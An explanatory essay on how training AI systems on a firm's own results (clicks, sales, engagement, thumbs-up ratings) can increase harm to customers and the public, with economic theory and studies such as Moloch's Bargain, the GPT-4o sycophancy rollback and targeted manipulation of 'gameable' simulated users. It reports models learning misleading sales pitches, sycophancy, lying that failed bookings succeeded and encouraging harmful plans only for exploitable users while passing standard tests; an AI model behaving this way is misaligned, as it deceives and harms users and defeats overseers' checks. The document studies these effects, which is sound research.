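# Harms to Third Parties When AI Is Trained on a Firm's Own Results

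## Whose costs does a firm's success metric leave out?

Companies can train AI systems on their own business results. For example, a firm that wants better advertisements can use data on which past advertisements people clicked to score a language model's text, then adjust the model until its text scores higher. An outcome metric is a result that a firm measures and uses to judge or train a system, such as revenue, customer retention or completed tasks. In training, the metric supplies the reward, the number that the system is adjusted to increase. Most of the figures a firm can easily collect measure what the firm gains. They reflect losses to its customers, its competitors or the public late, only partly or not at all, and training does nothing to reduce losses that do not lower the reward.

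A large example is AdLlama, Meta's language model for suggesting new wordings for advertisers' copy, described in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers measured success by click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of views. They started from old campaigns in which advertisers had tried several texts with the same image and audience, so that differences in clicks were due to the wording. From these comparisons they built a second model that scores a text by how well it should perform. They then trained the writing model further to earn high scores, with penalties for length and for drifting far from the original model. In a ten-week trial in early 2024 with 34,849 US advertisers, those who had AdLlama got click-through rates 6.7% higher than those who had a model that only imitated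 good advertisements.

This reward accounts for the people who saw the advertisements only through their clicks, and a click counts the same whether the person went on to buy something useful or regretted it. It is unknown whether AdLlama left anyone worse off, since the trial's main measures were clicks, views and the number of advertisements and variations that advertisers created. Advertisers ultimately want purchases, but the reward uses clicks because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. Jiang and colleagues expect the method to suit online shops, customer support and educational technology as well. Newer systems use rewards tied more closely to sales. *RELATE* (2026) includes conversion rate, the rate at which advertisements lead to purchases or similar actions, in its reward for advertising text, along with quality and diversity. *SalesLoop* (2026) ranks sales leads for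 businesses such as car dealers and estate agents, and its reward is larger when a lead buys sooner.

### Principals, users and third parties

The terms used here for who gains and who loses come from economics and agency law. A principal is the party that an agent, human or artificial, acts for. From here on, the principal is the firm whose results the metric tracks, unless the text names another. The operator, or deployer, is the business that uses a developer's model in its own product or process. The user is the person who interacts with the system, often the operator's customer.

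In agency law, a "third party" is an outsider with whom an agent deals on the principal's behalf. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, argue that computer scientists have given such people too little thought. A wider definition suits outcome metrics better. It covers anyone the system affects whose gains and losses the metric does not count, which can include the firm's own customers.

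The same customer can be a principal under an AI developer's rules and a third party to a firm's revenue metric. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. A customer chatting with a shop's Claude-based assistant is an end user, so Anthropic wants the model to help them. But if the shop judges the assistant by revenue, the metric counts only what that customer pays.

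In a hypothetical case from Riedl and Desai, a user asks a shopping agent for an item at less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that deployed the agent has a deal with the seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. A count of the deployer's completed tasks would include the purchase but not the extra $25 the user paid. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the model providers, advertisers and others whose interests may influence an agent that the user believes is working for them.

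### Direct and social alignment

Researchers call the task of giving AI systems the right goals the alignment problem. The economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit split it in two according to whose goals are at stake. As Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, define the terms, a system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it costs others. It has social alignment when its goals take account of the welfare of everyone it affects. (Their "operator" is whoever creates, runs and controls the system, so it covers the developer too.)

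They give two examples. Ted builds a program to screen job applicants' resumes and leaves race out of the training data because he wants to avoid racial bias. The program picks up names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, and its decisions are biased anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that it sharply increases political polarisation but does not change course. This is a failure of social alignment rather than direct alignment, because the system did the job Mark gave it.

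What separates the two cases is the operator's wishes, and the amount of harm has no bearing on it. Korinek and Balwit in fact tell Mark's story twice. In the other version the polarisation dismays him, and the same system with the same effects becomes a failure of direct alignment: he specified too narrow a goal. One can turn Ted's story round in the same way. Had he not cared about bias, his screener would have been directly aligned, and the applicants it wrongly rejected would have been no better off. (The polarisation is a premise of the example. How far real engagement systems cause it is an empirical matter.)

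The distinction matters because a firm has its own reasons to repair a direct failure. Better engineering would help Ted, but it would give Mark a more effective version of what he already has. More accurate measurement would not solve Mark's kind of problem, since even a perfectly audited revenue figure measures only revenue. LaCroix (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, which separates three sources of misalignment: badly specified objectives, poor information about what a system is doing, and conflict among the people it affects. Fixing one does not fix the others, so a system can perform almost perfectly, and people can see exactly what it is doing, while it still serves one group at the expense of another.

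Economists call such costs externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party who decides. The standard example is a polluting factory, which Helbling also uses in *Externalities*, a primer from the International Monetary Fund. The owner weighs private costs, such as wages and materials, but ignores the neighbours' medical bills. Because the private costs are lower than the total cost to society, the factory produces too much. Internalizing the externality means making the party that causes the cost bear it.

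Korinek and Balwit apply the idea to any AI system that affects people without their agreement and without compensating them. They argue that a system that manipulates consumers into buying on false pretexts imposes an externality on those consumers, even though they made the purchase themselves. Social alignment allows some of these harms, since a system that creates a great deal of value may well be worth having even if it displaces some jobs. Some systems, such as tools for scientific discovery, benefit outsiders far more than their makers.

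### Which losses come back to the metric

A customer's loss can affect the firm if the customer notices it, blames the firm and can respond, by asking for a refund or by shopping elsewhere next time. Even then, the loss may not show up in the metric the firm uses. A refund lowers net revenue but does not change a click-through rate or a conversion logged at the moment of sale. Retention falls when unhappy customers leave, but it does not separate people who stay because they like the service from people who stay because leaving is a nuisance. Some losses never affect the firm at all, such as the $25 that nobody knew about or a sum too small to complain about. Repeat business is also a weak check where people buy rarely, as they do with houses and cars, two of the trades that *SalesLoop* considers.

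The firm pays any fines, but its success metric often leaves them out. A penalty may arrive years after the sale and come out of the legal department's budget, while the model learns from this month's conversions. Unless someone at the company changes the reward to account for the fine, the system will keep behaving as it did before.

A firm's success metric usually counts a rival's lost sale as a gain. The rival's loss hurts the firm's results only if the rival responds by cutting its price, improving its product or winning in court. Most of the time, nobody wants the firm to bear that loss in any other way. Korinek and Balwit consider two corporations whose AI systems compete fiercely, each gaining market share at the other's expense. They class the systems as socially aligned despite the large harm to the loser, because society permits such competition as long as it benefits consumers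 and stays within the law. The case is different when a rival loses customers to false claims, because the buyers are also harmed by switching to a product that is not what they thought it was.

Members of the public often have no dealings with the firm, so they can't claim a refund or stop buying from it. In principle they could pay the firm to stop. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that such bargaining can deal with externalities, but Helbling notes that it requires clear property rights, low negotiating costs and equally informed parties. Millions of people who each lose a little privacy, perhaps without knowing that an algorithm was involved, fall far short of those conditions. The remaining options are law, taxation and informal pressure from employees, consumers and shareholders. All of these depend on someone knowing about the harm, and Korinek and Balwit observe that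 an operator may be unaware of it and have little incentive to find out.

Some public losses come through market prices. If AI systems reduce the demand for labour and wages fall, workers lose. Economists call this a pecuniary externality and treat it separately from pollution because a price change that hurts one side of a market helps the other, in this case employers. It can still greatly change the distribution of income, and where markets work badly it can also lower total welfare.

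### A price rise in numbers

People tend to use the word "overcharge" for two different things, which a small example can separate. A firm sells a subscription to 100 people for $10 a month, and each subscription costs $6 to provide. Each $1 increase in price loses the firm five buyers, so the buyer who values the subscription most would pay almost $30. No rival sells anything similar, and people who stop buying go without. The firm's pricing system now raises the price to $12. In the table, buyers' surplus is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay.

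| Per month | At $10 | At $12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Revenue | $1,000 | $1,080 | +$80 |
| Firm's profit | $400 | $540 | +$140 |
| Buyers' surplus | $1,000 | $810 | −$190 |
| Profit plus surplus | $1,400 | $1,350 | −$50 |

The 90 people who stay pay $2 more each, which transfers $180 from them to the firm and leaves the total value unchanged. The ten who leave valued the subscription at about $11 on average, and it cost $6 to provide, so each of those sales had created $5 of value. That $50 is now lost, and no one gains it. The buyers lose $10 of it, and the firm loses the other $40 in margin. A profit metric counts only the firm's $40 as a loss, and the extra $180 more than covers it.

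Economists agree that the missing $50 is a loss. Whether the $180 is a harm depends on how you add up welfare. Korinek and Balwit describe one method that sums everyone's consumption, in which case the transfer cancels out. They also describe a Rawlsian method, which looks only at the worst-off member of society, so it matters a good deal who the 90 subscribers are. Someone who knowingly pays $12 has agreed to the price, so it is awkward to call the extra $2 an externality in Korinek and Balwit's sense, but it is still a loss that the metric does not count.

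The metric also affects how high the price goes. With these numbers, revenue is highest at $15 and profit at $18. The sum of profit and surplus is highest at $6, which just covers the cost of providing the subscription and leaves nothing for the firm's fixed costs.

Now suppose the firm keeps the price at $10 and improves the product, and 30 people switch to it from a rival with the same price and costs. The rival loses $120 in profit, which may be painful for its owners and staff. Economists do not count this as a harm to correct, because the firm gains the same $120 and the people who switched have something they like better. The two months look much alike on a chart of the firm's profit, which rises by $140 with the higher price and by $120 with the better product, before subtracting the cost of the improvement.

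## Why would training on a firm's results increase harm to others?

Training makes a model do more of whatever has earned a high reward. When the reward is sales, pitches that mislead buyers will become more common if they sell better than the rest, even if nobody at the firm wants this. Let R be a text's reward and H the harm it does to people whose interests the metric doesn't measure. If R doesn't include H, training puts no direct pressure on H, which changes only to the extent that it is correlated with R.

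### How training shifts probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every text it could write in reply to a request. In a common form of reinforcement learning, developers adjust these probabilities to raise the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. AdLlama's training included a penalty of this kind. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they come apart. The developer then maximises

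average R − (1/λ) × KL(new model, starting model)

where λ sets how hard the training pushes. With a small λ, departures from the starting model are expensive, and with a large λ they are cheap.

The best solution has a simple form. Let p₀(y) be the starting probability of a text y, and p(y) its probability after training. Then

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(λR(y)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof that no other set of probabilities does as well.

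The effect on harm follows in a few lines. Suppose λ rises slightly. The logarithm of p(y) then changes at the rate R(y) − E[R], where E[R] is the model's current average reward. Texts that beat the average become more common and the others become rarer. The probability itself changes at the rate p(y) × (R(y) − E[R]). Multiplying by H(y) and adding up over all texts gives the change in average harm:

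rate of change of E[H] = E[R × H] − E[R] × E[H] = Cov(R, H)

This is the covariance of reward and harm under the current model. It is positive when more harmful texts tend to earn higher rewards, so training increases harm if harmful tactics raise sales. If those tactics lower sales, the covariance is negative and training reduces harm.

### Three sales pitches

Suppose that before training, 90% of the sales pitches a shop's model writes are honest, 9% exaggerate and 1% are false. Honest pitches lead to a purchase 10% of the time, exaggerated ones 14% and false ones 20%. An honest pitch does no harm, an exaggerated one does 1 unit and a false one does 5. The reward is the purchase rate, and the shop trains with λ = 20. It then runs a second round with the same λ, starting from the resulting model.

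| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pitches | 90% | 76.6% | 47.6% |
| Exaggerated pitches | 9% | 17.1% | 23.6% |
| False pitches | 1% | 6.3% | 28.9% |
| Purchases per pitch | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.138 |
| Expected harm per pitch | 0.14 | 0.49 | 1.68 |

The first round raises purchases by about 8% and makes expected harm about 3.5 times as large. A manager looking at the sales figures would see a modest success. Most pitches are still honest, so someone who read a handful might notice nothing wrong.

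Harm also grows faster as training goes on. The covariance rises from about 0.008 at the start to 0.032 by the end of the first round, because by then false pitches are common enough to strongly affect the average. The second round adds to the first because the penalty now measures distance from a model that has already shifted. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) notes the same build-up in diffusion models, the type used in many image generators. If a firm retrains every month on its latest sales, each time starting from last month's model, small changes could add up to a large one.

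The result reverses if buyers see through the shop's tricks. Suppose exaggerated pitches sell 8% of the time and false ones 4%. The same first round then makes the shop more honest, though it wasn't trying to be, and cuts expected harm from 0.14 to 0.08.

Expected harm can also fall early in training and then rise. Suppose 9% of the starting pitches contain clumsy lies that sell only 4% of the time, 1% contain polished lies that sell 20% of the time, and each pitch of either kind does 5 units of harm. At λ = 10, expected harm has fallen from 0.50 to 0.39 because the clumsy lies are disappearing, so a safety check at that point would be reassuring. At λ = 40, expected harm has risen to 1.9, and more than a third of all pitches contain polished lies.

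### Does the covariance predict what real models do?

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a version of the covariance result for any behaviour that can be scored, and warn about reversals of this kind. They apply the result to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Their rewards come from reward models, which predict how people would rate a reply.

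The researchers took a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, choosing from more replies made the model more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. However, the experiment selected among finished replies, which is simpler than training, and used ratings rather than sales.

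Training should change harm little when the reward is unrelated to it. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared models' replies to unsafe requests, such as instructions to produce hate speech, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in maths or coding. The rate of harmful replies was about 3 percentage points lower after training. Solving an algebra problem has little to do with agreeing to write hate speech, but a sales reward is related to harm because what a buyer believes about the product affects both the sale and the harm.

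The same study also shows a limit of the covariance argument. Two models that other teams had trained to imitate worked solutions gave harmful replies about 25 percentage points more often than the model they started from, although nothing in that training rewarded harm. The formula assumes that training can adjust the probability of each text separately, but in a real network, changing one behaviour can alter others that seem unrelated. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code suggested that a user hire an assassin to deal with marital troubles.

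Actual training also only approximates the ideal solution, and some current methods omit the explicit penalty. According to *The Path Not Taken* (2025), each update in such methods still keeps the model close to where it was. I would therefore trust the covariance more for the direction of an effect than for its size.

The increase also depends on the starting model. A behavior with zero probability stays at zero however much training multiplies it, and Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification nearly vanishes when the starting model almost always behaves one way. If only one pitch in 10,000 had been false at the start, fewer than one in 1,000 would be false after the first round, though further rounds would eventually make false pitches noticeable.

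### What the economics of pay adds

Economists found a related problem in paying people by results. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. When the duties compete for the worker's attention, strong incentives for the measured ones draw effort away from the rest. Workers on piece rates may produce more goods of lower quality, or wear out the machines. Critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. When duties support each other, however, paying for one can improve both.

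The trade-off is easiest to see with two tasks, one that the employer measures perfectly and one that the employer cannot measure at all. The best rate of pay for the measured task is then

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more measured and unmeasured work, respectively. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the employee gives up for each extra unit of measured work. So the employer should pay what the measured work is worth, minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

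Sometimes it is best to offer no incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of home remodelling, where a bonus for finishing on time could make the builder less courteous and less careful about details. If those qualities are essential, and the builder will do a reasonable amount of work anyway, a fixed fee is better.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a model. Most people dislike work beyond some point, but Hadfield and Koh note that developers can, at least in principle, design an AI agent's rewards so that it does not shirk. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, instead assume that a model has limited computation, so using more of it on what the evaluation covers leaves less for everything else. They prove that, under this assumption, a model that responds to an incomplete evaluation puts too little into what the evaluation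 misses. For instance, a shopping assistant rewarded for completing orders might skip checking whether a product claim is true. Work on measured qualities can also improve unmeasured ones, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence, but Wang and Huang expect this only to reduce the problem.

The multitask result doesn't explain the false sales pitch well. Writing that a battery lasts six hours takes no more computation than writing that it lasts ten, so the lie becomes more common because it sells, not because effort has moved away from honesty. The covariance is a better guide to harms like this one. The multitask result is more useful for harms of neglect, such as unchecked claims or omitted warnings.

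The two settings also differ in what the principal wants. A school wants curious pupils and a factory wants working machines, so both have a reason to limit incentive pay. Wang and Huang likewise assume that the principal values every aspect of quality. But a firm may place no value on avoiding an outsider's loss. B₂ is then zero, and under the formula the firm does best by rewarding the measured work at its full value. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the multitask result explains failures of direct alignment, which the firm would like to fix. It gives Mark, who knows about the polarisation and carries on, no reason to hold back.

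### What competition does to a firm that holds back

A shop that dislikes its model's false pitches could train the model less hard, forbid them or subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. Each would probably reduce its sales. In the example, a shop that used only honest pitches would make 100 sales per 1,000 pitches, while a rival would make 113 after one round of training. The rival can spend the extra income on advertising or lower prices. Unless the honest shop has some other advantage, it loses market share, and the average pitch in the market becomes less honest even if neither shop changes its policy. The public usually bears the harm from deceptive marketing and disinformation, as El and Zou (2025) observe in *Moloch's Bargain*, and firms may face consequences only when a court finds them liable.

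Hadfield and Koh describe a similar pressure in bargaining. People often do better by sending a negotiator who is less eager than they are to reach a deal. Human negotiators can only be so stubborn, but a developer could in theory give an AI agent almost any preferences. If both sides choose very stubborn agents, they may reject deals that would have benefited everyone. Hadfield and Koh raise this as a theoretical possibility and do not claim to have observed it.

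Competition can also help customers, because people who feel cheated can switch to another seller, which they may be unable to do under a monopoly. Whether competition makes false sales pitches more or less profitable depends on how much buyers find out, and when.

### Reputation and repeat business

The obvious objection, which is right in many trades, is that cheating customers is bad business. A firm that depends on repeat customers stands to lose more from a lie than it gains, so a sensible measure of its results should already discourage lying. The three-pitch example can show why this holds.

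Suppose the shop counts purchases over a year, and each satisfied buyer comes back to buy twice more. Half of those who bought after an exaggerated pitch are disappointed and never return, and no one who believed a false pitch returns. Per 1,000 pitches, honest ones now bring in 300 purchases, exaggerated ones 280 and false ones 200. The same training at λ = 20 now halves expected harm, from 0.14 to 0.07.

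The assumption that every deceived buyer leaves does a lot of the work here. Suppose some never notice and come back twice like everyone else. A false pitch makes twice as many first sales as an honest one, so it remains the better earner unless more than three-quarters of the deceived buyers leave. (This treats all purchases as equally profitable and ignores the delay before repeat sales.)

Even when buyers notice that the pitch was false and leave, the reward falls only if they blame the shop and the measurement window is long enough to record their leaving. If the shop counts only first purchases, the reward is the same as in the original example, and training still favours the false pitch however many customers leave.

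Large technology firms have seen changes that harmed users improve the firm's results in ordinary experiments. Kohavi and colleagues (2012) describe a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave some users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, presumably because people had to search again and clicked on advertisements instead of the results. A system trained on those two figures would have been rewarded for making search worse. Greg Linden (2012) recalls that at Amazon, pop-up advertisements won tests that compared versions of the site. They stayed up for months, until the company could show that they were hurting long-term revenue as well as customers.

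Measuring results over a longer period can change what a firm does. *Focus on the Long-Term*, a 2015 paper from Google, reports that people who had seen poor ads learned to ignore later ones. The researchers built a model to predict these long-term effects from measures available within a short experiment. Google then gave ad quality more weight in its auctions and halved the number of ads it showed on mobile search. Once it could measure the damage, Google had good reason to act because its own revenue was at stake.

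The objection is much weaker for people who never deal with the firm. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied 40 cases in which British authorities announced penalties against listed companies, most of them financial. They measured how far each share price moved beyond what the wider market would explain, subtracted the fine and any compensation, and counted the rest as reputational loss. This loss averaged 2.3% of a firm's market value when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. They found no significant reputational loss when it had hurt outsiders, for example through weak controls on money laundering, although the average fine in those cases was a larger share of the firm's value.

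The study included only 14 cases of harm to outsiders, so it could easily have missed a small effect. But these cases were especially likely to damage a firm's reputation, because a regulator had found the misconduct and publicly named the firm. Most of the harm a sales model might do would get far less attention.

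## What happened when models were trained to win customers, votes and attention?

By the covariance argument, training a model to sell should make it less honest if dishonest pitches sell better. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou tried this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive while staying faithful to the product description, biography or article.

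### Winning over a simulated audience

Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, played the buyers, voters and readers. It used short biographies of 20 characters, some of them from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The model in training wrote two versions of each text, and the characters chose between them. El and Zou used these choices in two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. Text feedback did the same and also trained the model to predict the audience's comments on both versions.

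Each trained model then competed against the untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The table shows how far its win rate rose above 50% (a tie), in percentage points. It also shows the share of texts that contained each harm before and after training, as graded by GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model.

| Task and model | Method | Win rate above 50% | Misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation (other tasks) | Populism (elections) or unsafe encouragement (social media) |
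|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | Rejection | +0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% | |
| Sales, Qwen | Feedback | +0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% | |
| Sales, Llama | Rejection | +6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% | |
| Sales, Llama | Feedback | +5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% | |
| Elections, Qwen | Rejection | +2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Elections, Qwen | Feedback | +3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Elections, Llama | Rejection | +4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
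| Elections, Llama | Feedback | +4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | Rejection | +5.44 | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Social media, Qwen | Feedback | +7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | Rejection | +2.82 | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Social media, Llama | Feedback | +2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

In the abstract, El and Zou report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The abstract's election figures pair a gain by Llama with harms by Qwen.

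The absolute numbers are often small. Misrepresentation by Qwen rose by 57% after rejection fine-tuning, but only from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. A difference that small could easily be chance, and Qwen's win rate hardly moved. The clearest increase is in Qwen's social media posts, where text feedback raised the win rate by 7.5 points and nearly tripled disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though the posts became more popular.

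Overall, 18 of the 20 harm rates rose. El and Zou then repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training raised the win rates again, but only 13 of the 20 harm rates rose. Misrepresentation and populism increased for both models under both methods, while unsafe encouragement fell in three of the four cases. Llama's misrepresentation rose more with this audience than with the first, from 2.44% to 3.58% after text feedback.

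These rates also depend on what the grader counted. The grader marked a text as disinformation if it contained numbers that were not in the source. One post, for example, changed the reported death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, from 78 to 80. A false claim without a number would not count. For populism, the grader looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which many people would consider ordinary campaigning.

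People labelled 20 sample texts for each measure and agreed with the grader on 18 of them for four measures and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. That agreement is decent, but only about half of the samples were clean, and ten clean pitches are too few to show whether the grader wrongly flags 1% of clean pitches. If it does, those errors alone could explain all the misrepresentation it found in Qwen's pitches before training.

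Real people found the trained model's pitches more persuasive. El and Zou showed each of 40 people pairs of pitches for about 25 products, one by the original Llama and one by Llama after text feedback, and asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy. The 38 people who passed the attention checks picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulation's 55.9%. Nobody in this test spent any money, however. Whether deception helped is less clear. At the grader's rate of 2.60%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a misrepresentation, so most of the advantage probably came from pitches that the grader considered honest.

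The simulation also leaves out everything that happens after a sale. One trained pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. A simulated shopper who chooses the case for that reason never opens the parcel or asks for a refund. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims. The experiment counts only first purchases, where false pitches do best.

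Later findings are mixed. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that misaligned behaviour can emerge when reinforcement learning rewards persuasion alone, even without any instruction to misbehave, and that safeguards can reduce it. On KnownLieBench, a test of lying, business-directed training did not measurably increase lies. AdLlama learned from real clicks, but its trial did not examine whether the advertisements were accurate. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on real purchases and then measures how often it misleads buyers.

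### Misleading only the users who reward it

A model that treats most people well and a few very badly can still have a low average harm rate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' ratings, such as a thumbs up. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk with simulated users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated ones.

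In one setting, the user wants to book a ticket and the chatbot's booking tool fails. The user can't see the error and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot admits it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In another setting, modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.

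Williams and colleagues had designed these users to reward bad answers, so it is not very surprising that the model learned to give them. In a more telling experiment, only 2% of the therapy users were "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Background notes in the prompt hinted at which users these were, for example by describing them as gullible. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible.

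This kind of harm is easy to miss. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none with a gameable user. Standard tests didn't detect the harm either, as the model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were no different after this training than before.

To reduce the harm, the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm itself, even when such examples made up three-quarters of the data. They also tried having another model remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

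Larger models can be more or less harmful under such training, depending on the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were gameable. The larger models exploited these users less in the therapy setting, but more when acting as general assistants that gave advice on risky behaviour or answered political questions. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the difference to features such as the therapist role and whether the prompt openly identified gameable users or the model had to infer this from how they wrote.

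All the users in these two studies were simulated. The results show what a model can learn if some people reward harmful advice, but they can't show how common such people are.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a related problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began a full rollback three days later.

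OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and its A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to different versions, suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went with the user data, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

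*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate versions on users. According to four employees, users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI does not say that it used return visits as a reward in training. But choosing the version that people return to most also favours whatever brings them back, much as keeping the highest-scoring of several replies made models more sycophantic in Shapira and colleagues' experiment.

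This is the best evidence from a real product that user metrics can favour a model that serves its users badly. It doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including the model's memory.

The harm to users is harder to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't explain crises that developed over months. But OpenAI replaced it with a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as too sycophantic. Individual cases can't show how many of these crises would have happened with a different model.

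OpenAI noticed the problem with the April update quickly because many users complained straight away. The people the update affected most may have been less likely to complain. Some of the people in the Times investigation came back every day for hours, which would count as a success on a retention metric. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less validating default model in August. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

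### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

Other companies have used engagement as a reward more directly. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe a system at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a reply and whether they would ask for a different one. The chatbot then drafted several replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

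In a 30-day trial by Irvine and colleagues, choosing a chatbot's replies only by whether they were predicted to keep the conversation going made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention by 12.1%. Choosing replies by both this prediction and a second one made conversations only 16.8% longer but raised retention by 30.3%. A firm that rewards long conversations may therefore get a different chatbot from one that rewards return visits. The trial did not measure whether either version harmed users.

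There is some reason to worry about rewarding models for longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real chatbot conversations, including some by people who exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was over 50% longer. These are correlations, and people already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to turn romantic. But if such messages do keep people talking, rewarding length will encourage models to send them.

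Meta trained a model on a different sign of approval, the heart that users can add to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using Meta AI (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance that a user would add a heart. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than a version that gave them no weight.

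The model's helpfulness and safety scores fell, however, and its tone became more "positive and bubbly". The reward model for hearts sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because users seldom react warmly to them. Too much weight on hearts could also make the model repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", since people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Another AI model assigned the safety scores, so the drop is a warning sign but doesn't show how many people were harmed.

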